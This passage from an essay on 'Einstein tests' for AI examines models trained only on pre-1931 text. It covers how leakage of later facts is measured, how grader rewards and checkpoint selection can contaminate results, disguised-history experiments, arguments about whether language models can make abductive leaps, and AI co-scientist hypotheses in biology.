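The cutoff date makes a large difference to what the test measures. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, a first calculation of how gravity bends light, and the principle that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would still have to find the curvature of space and time and the equations that govern it, but it would already have that principle, which Einstein called the happiest thought of his life. A cutoff just before 1905 would exclude all of this work and make the test much harder. Einstein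 also wrote these papers in German, while researchers have so far trained such models mainly on English text.

### Building a model from old text

Michael Hla's GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents Talkie, the largest of the three, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931.

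Almost all of this text is transcribed from scanned pages. Levine and colleagues found that a model learns only 30 per cent as efficiently from standard machine transcriptions as from human ones. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription is more accurate but sometimes inserts modern facts into the old text. Luo and colleagues also had to delete library stamps, catalogue numbers and web addresses that people had later added to the books.

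The first stage of training teaches a model only to continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of questions and answers, which modern models usually write or grade. For Talkie, Levine and colleagues took their first examples from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopaedias and similar works. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge Talkie's answers, and finished with practice conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that using modern models in this way inevitably makes Talkie's behaviour less true to its period. An earlier version answered in numbered lists like those on modern websites after going through the process.

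Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM's training examples, in which every answer uses only words from a passage written before 1913, plus common words such as "the". However, Claude Opus wrote the first thousand questions, which people then checked for knowledge from after the cutoff.

### How researchers measure leakage

Later text that slips past the cutoff is called leakage. One way to look for it is to measure how much descriptions of dated events surprise the model:

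surprise = −log₂(P) / n

Here P is the probability the model assigns to the description, and n is the description's length in bytes, roughly one per letter. A surprise of 1 means each extra letter halves the probability on average. If no later text has leaked into the training data, surprise should rise for events after the cutoff. Luo and colleagues found this rise in the date-limited models, while a modern model's surprise stayed nearly flat from 1700 to the present.

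An average can hide a few leaked facts, so Luo and colleagues also questioned the models about 1,744 historical events. Each question described an event and asked what it was and when it happened. An answer counted as recall if it gave correct information that was not in the question, even if the year was wrong. The table shows the results for versions trained to answer questions. The last column gives the models' scores before that training on difficult school science questions, most of which have four options.

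| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff recalled | Events after the cutoff recalled | Science questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% | 27.9% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% | 35.6% |

The small leakage figures may understate how much the training text reveals about later events, because the models also recall few of the events they were meant to learn. TypewriterLM recalled about a fifth of the earlier events. If it recalls leaked facts at the same rate, its training text may cover about 3 per cent of the later events. For an Einstein test, a single leaked article on relativity could spoil the result.

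Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that dated some journals by the year the series began. Volumes from decades later therefore passed the date filter. Talkie can name the main laws of Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and give some details of the Second World War. According to the model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 was also trained on some text from after 1900, and Hla trained a separate version without it.

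### Showing GPT-1900 the photoelectric effect

Hla also trained GPT-1900 to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain. One is the photoelectric effect. Faint blue light can knock electrons out of a metal where bright red light cannot, which makes no sense if a wave's energy depends only on its brightness. Einstein's 1905 explanation was that light delivers its energy in packets proportional to its frequency f. The fastest electrons then leave with energy

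K = hf − W

where h is Planck's constant and W is the energy needed to escape from the metal. The other experiments concerned the glow of hot objects and radioactive decay.

According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the model trained on general text, then on physics texts, and then on examples of questions and answers. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and a reward makes the better ones more likely. This version scored 0.58 on Hla's physics test, and a later one did better. The score is hard to interpret because the card describes the task as explaining why the old physics fails. A model could do that well without proposing packets of light, let alone the equation for K.

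The task also reveals part of the discovery. It presents evidence that the older physics cannot explain, whereas physicists in 1900 had to work out which puzzles called for new laws. Astronomers faced the same difficulty with the orbits of Uranus and Mercury, and only Mercury's required a new law. Choosing the photoelectric effect from the hundreds of open questions of the period is also a hint, because we now know that it mattered.

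Rewards can leak an answer to a model even if its training text doesn't contain it. Suppose a grader who knows modern physics gives higher marks to answers that mention packets of energy. After a few hundred rounds the model will write about packets, but the idea will have come from the grader. The card describes the rewards only as "physics reasoning rewards", so it is unclear whether they favoured the modern explanation.

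Hla published the version from training step 385, where the test score peaked. Hla therefore used the same test to help choose the model and to assess it, which makes the score partly an accommodation. Assessing the model on a fresh set of problems would have avoided this.

A further doubt is that the physics texts may have contained the central idea. According to the card for *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, the version that Hla used as the foundation for the physics models had trained on physics texts from up to 1905, and Max Planck had proposed in 1900 that hot objects exchange energy in packets. Hla's sister model *GPT-1905* does have Planck's early work within its cutoff, according to its card. For that model, extending the idea of packets from hot objects to light would be a real step, but a smaller one than inventing the idea.

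### How little a failure would show

If GPT-1900 fails to find quantum theory, that tells us almost nothing about the strongest AI systems of 2026. It got 23.9 per cent of the science questions right, and guessing would give about 25 per cent. Qwen3-4B, a modern model of similar size, got 51.6 per cent. Some of that gap comes from the language of the tests. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in older English, GPT-1900 rose from 32 to 36 per cent and the modern models did worse. But a model this weak would almost certainly fail an Einstein test whether or not larger language models could pass one.

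Bigger models may not solve the problem, because the supply of old text is limited. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Benrimoh and colleagues accept that a system could fail their test because it had too little data, but still make discoveries with today's data.

Easier tests can already give informative results. Levine and colleagues showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, a programming language invented about sixty years after the model's 1930 cutoff, and asked it to write others. It managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. Given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet, for instance, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a modest success, but a model with that cutoff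 is very unlikely to have repeated the decoder from memory.

### Historical episodes with the names removed

Another approach is to test a modern model on disguised history. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a test of a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2025. The model had to pick which of two theories was a reinterpretation, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. A reinterpretation makes the same predictions as an existing theory with less hidden structure. Einstein's special relativity, for example, kept Lorentz's formulas and dropped the ether. In the disguised version, the researchers replaced every identifying name but kept the figures for how well each theory fitted the data.

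| Choice | Named | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Dark energy or dust that dims distant supernovae | 67% | 42% |
| Special relativity or Lorentz's ether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary crystals grown together | 100% | 50% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% |

The model still got relativity right in the disguised trials because the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2) is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. Excluding relativity, it was right in only 17 of 48 disguised trials, or 35 per cent. Removing the fit figures as well made little difference to the overall result.

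The paper's interpretation is that the model was recalling these episodes rather than judging them. Memory cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, however, because accuracy fell most on the invented cases, which have no history to recall.

The disguise removes not only the names but also ordinary words that can hint at which theory drops something unobservable. The test also covers only one fairly small model and five choices, each repeated twelve times. It is therefore better evidence that familiar names can inflate a score than that language models cannot judge theories.

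### Whether language models can make the leap

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot take the most important step in a discovery like Einstein's. Zahavy uses Charles Peirce's division of reasoning into deduction (working out what follows from premises), induction (finding patterns in many cases), and abduction (proposing an explanation for a surprising fact).

Observations gave little basis for inferring general relativity by induction, because Newton's law fitted almost all of them and astronomers could explain the exception, Mercury's orbit, with an unseen planet. Deduction needs premises, and Einstein got his by imagining that someone falling from a roof would feel no gravity. Zahavy concludes that language models are "structurally incapable" of arriving at premises this way because they have no physical experience, and suggests giving AI systems simulated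 worlds in which they can act.

Zahavy accepts that a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone supplied Einstein's physical assumptions. A system trained on everything up to 1911 would already have the most important of them. So by Zahavy's account, it might pass Hassabis's test without making the leap to those assumptions itself.

The historical argument shows that fitting data was not enough, but it does not show that physical imagination was the only alternative. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* lists four ideas in particle physics that came from requiring mathematical consistency. For instance, physicists proposed the charm quark so that certain unwanted processes would cancel in their calculations, and experimenters found it later. Zahavy allows that discovery in mathematics may rest on abstract structures instead of the senses. If so,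 it is unclear why theoretical physics could not sometimes work the same way.

Recall also cannot explain some of AI models' results in mathematics. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, note that AI models contributed in 2026 to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and to a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations in which the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Nobody had published either result, and finding a counterexample means constructing something new, but people had posed both problems long before.

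Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, think the skill AI lacks is choosing the question. They note that early AI systems for physics searched for explicit equations, while the best-known recent ones, such as AlphaFold and GraphCast, predict accurately but offer no theory. Unlike Zahavy, they attribute this to what developers have chosen to reward, which developers could change. That seems the safer conclusion, because AI systems may be able to do things they haven't yet done.

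### Predicting results that nobody has published

Researchers can avoid old text by testing modern models on discoveries made after their training ended. Uzunoglu and colleagues did this in two fields. Their models had to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties, and changes to DNA that would produce a given pattern of gene activity. A proposal counted as a discovery only if it exactly matched a result from after the model's cutoff.

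Their theory links discovery to facts that appear only once in the training data. If 100 of 1,000 recorded facts appear once, there is roughly a 10 per cent chance that the next fact will be one that nobody has recorded yet. A model whose probabilities match the world should therefore put about that much probability on unseen statements. Some of these will be true and many will be false. If a fraction γ of its plausible new statements is true, then

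discoveries / false statements = γ / (1 − γ)

When γ is 0.1, the model makes nine false statements for every discovery. In the experiments, training data with more one-off facts led to more discoveries in both fields. But the researchers had chosen the goal and the form of the answer, so the models were finding new members of a known family rather than new principles.

Proposing a hypothesis before anyone knows the answer is a stronger test of an AI system than rediscovery, because no text, reward or grader can contain the result. The best-known case from 2025 comes close to this. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London wanted to know how the same pieces of DNA, which spread between bacteria inside virus-like shells, had reached many different species. Google's Gemini-based AI co-scientist suggested that the shells pick up tails from different viruses, and that each tail fits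 different bacteria. Penadés's team had already confirmed this in the laboratory but had not published it.

Much of the answer had already been published, though. A 2023 paper by the same team showed that these pieces of DNA take tails from viruses, and the system had that paper as background. The remaining step was to infer that tails from viruses that infect other species would let the DNA cross between species. The people who wrote the question also knew the answer, the situation Benrimoh and colleagues wanted to prevent.

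In another case from 2025, the experiment came after the proposal. Gary Peltz's group at Stanford asked the same system for existing drugs that might reduce liver scarring. One suggestion was vorinostat, a cancer drug that blocks enzymes called histone deacetylases, and it reduced scarring in lab-grown human liver tissue. But the idea was not very new, because researchers had reported in 1999 that another drug of this type restrained the rat liver cells that produce scar tissue.

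These successes should be judged against what a specialist would have guessed from the same papers, just as the Titius–Bode rule's success with Uranus was less impressive when compared with a guess based on the known spacing of the planets. A liver specialist who knew the 1999 result could easily have proposed trying vorinostat. The bacterial hypothesis is better evidence of an ability to find new explanations, because the specialists who wrote the 2023 paper did not immediately see the remaining step.
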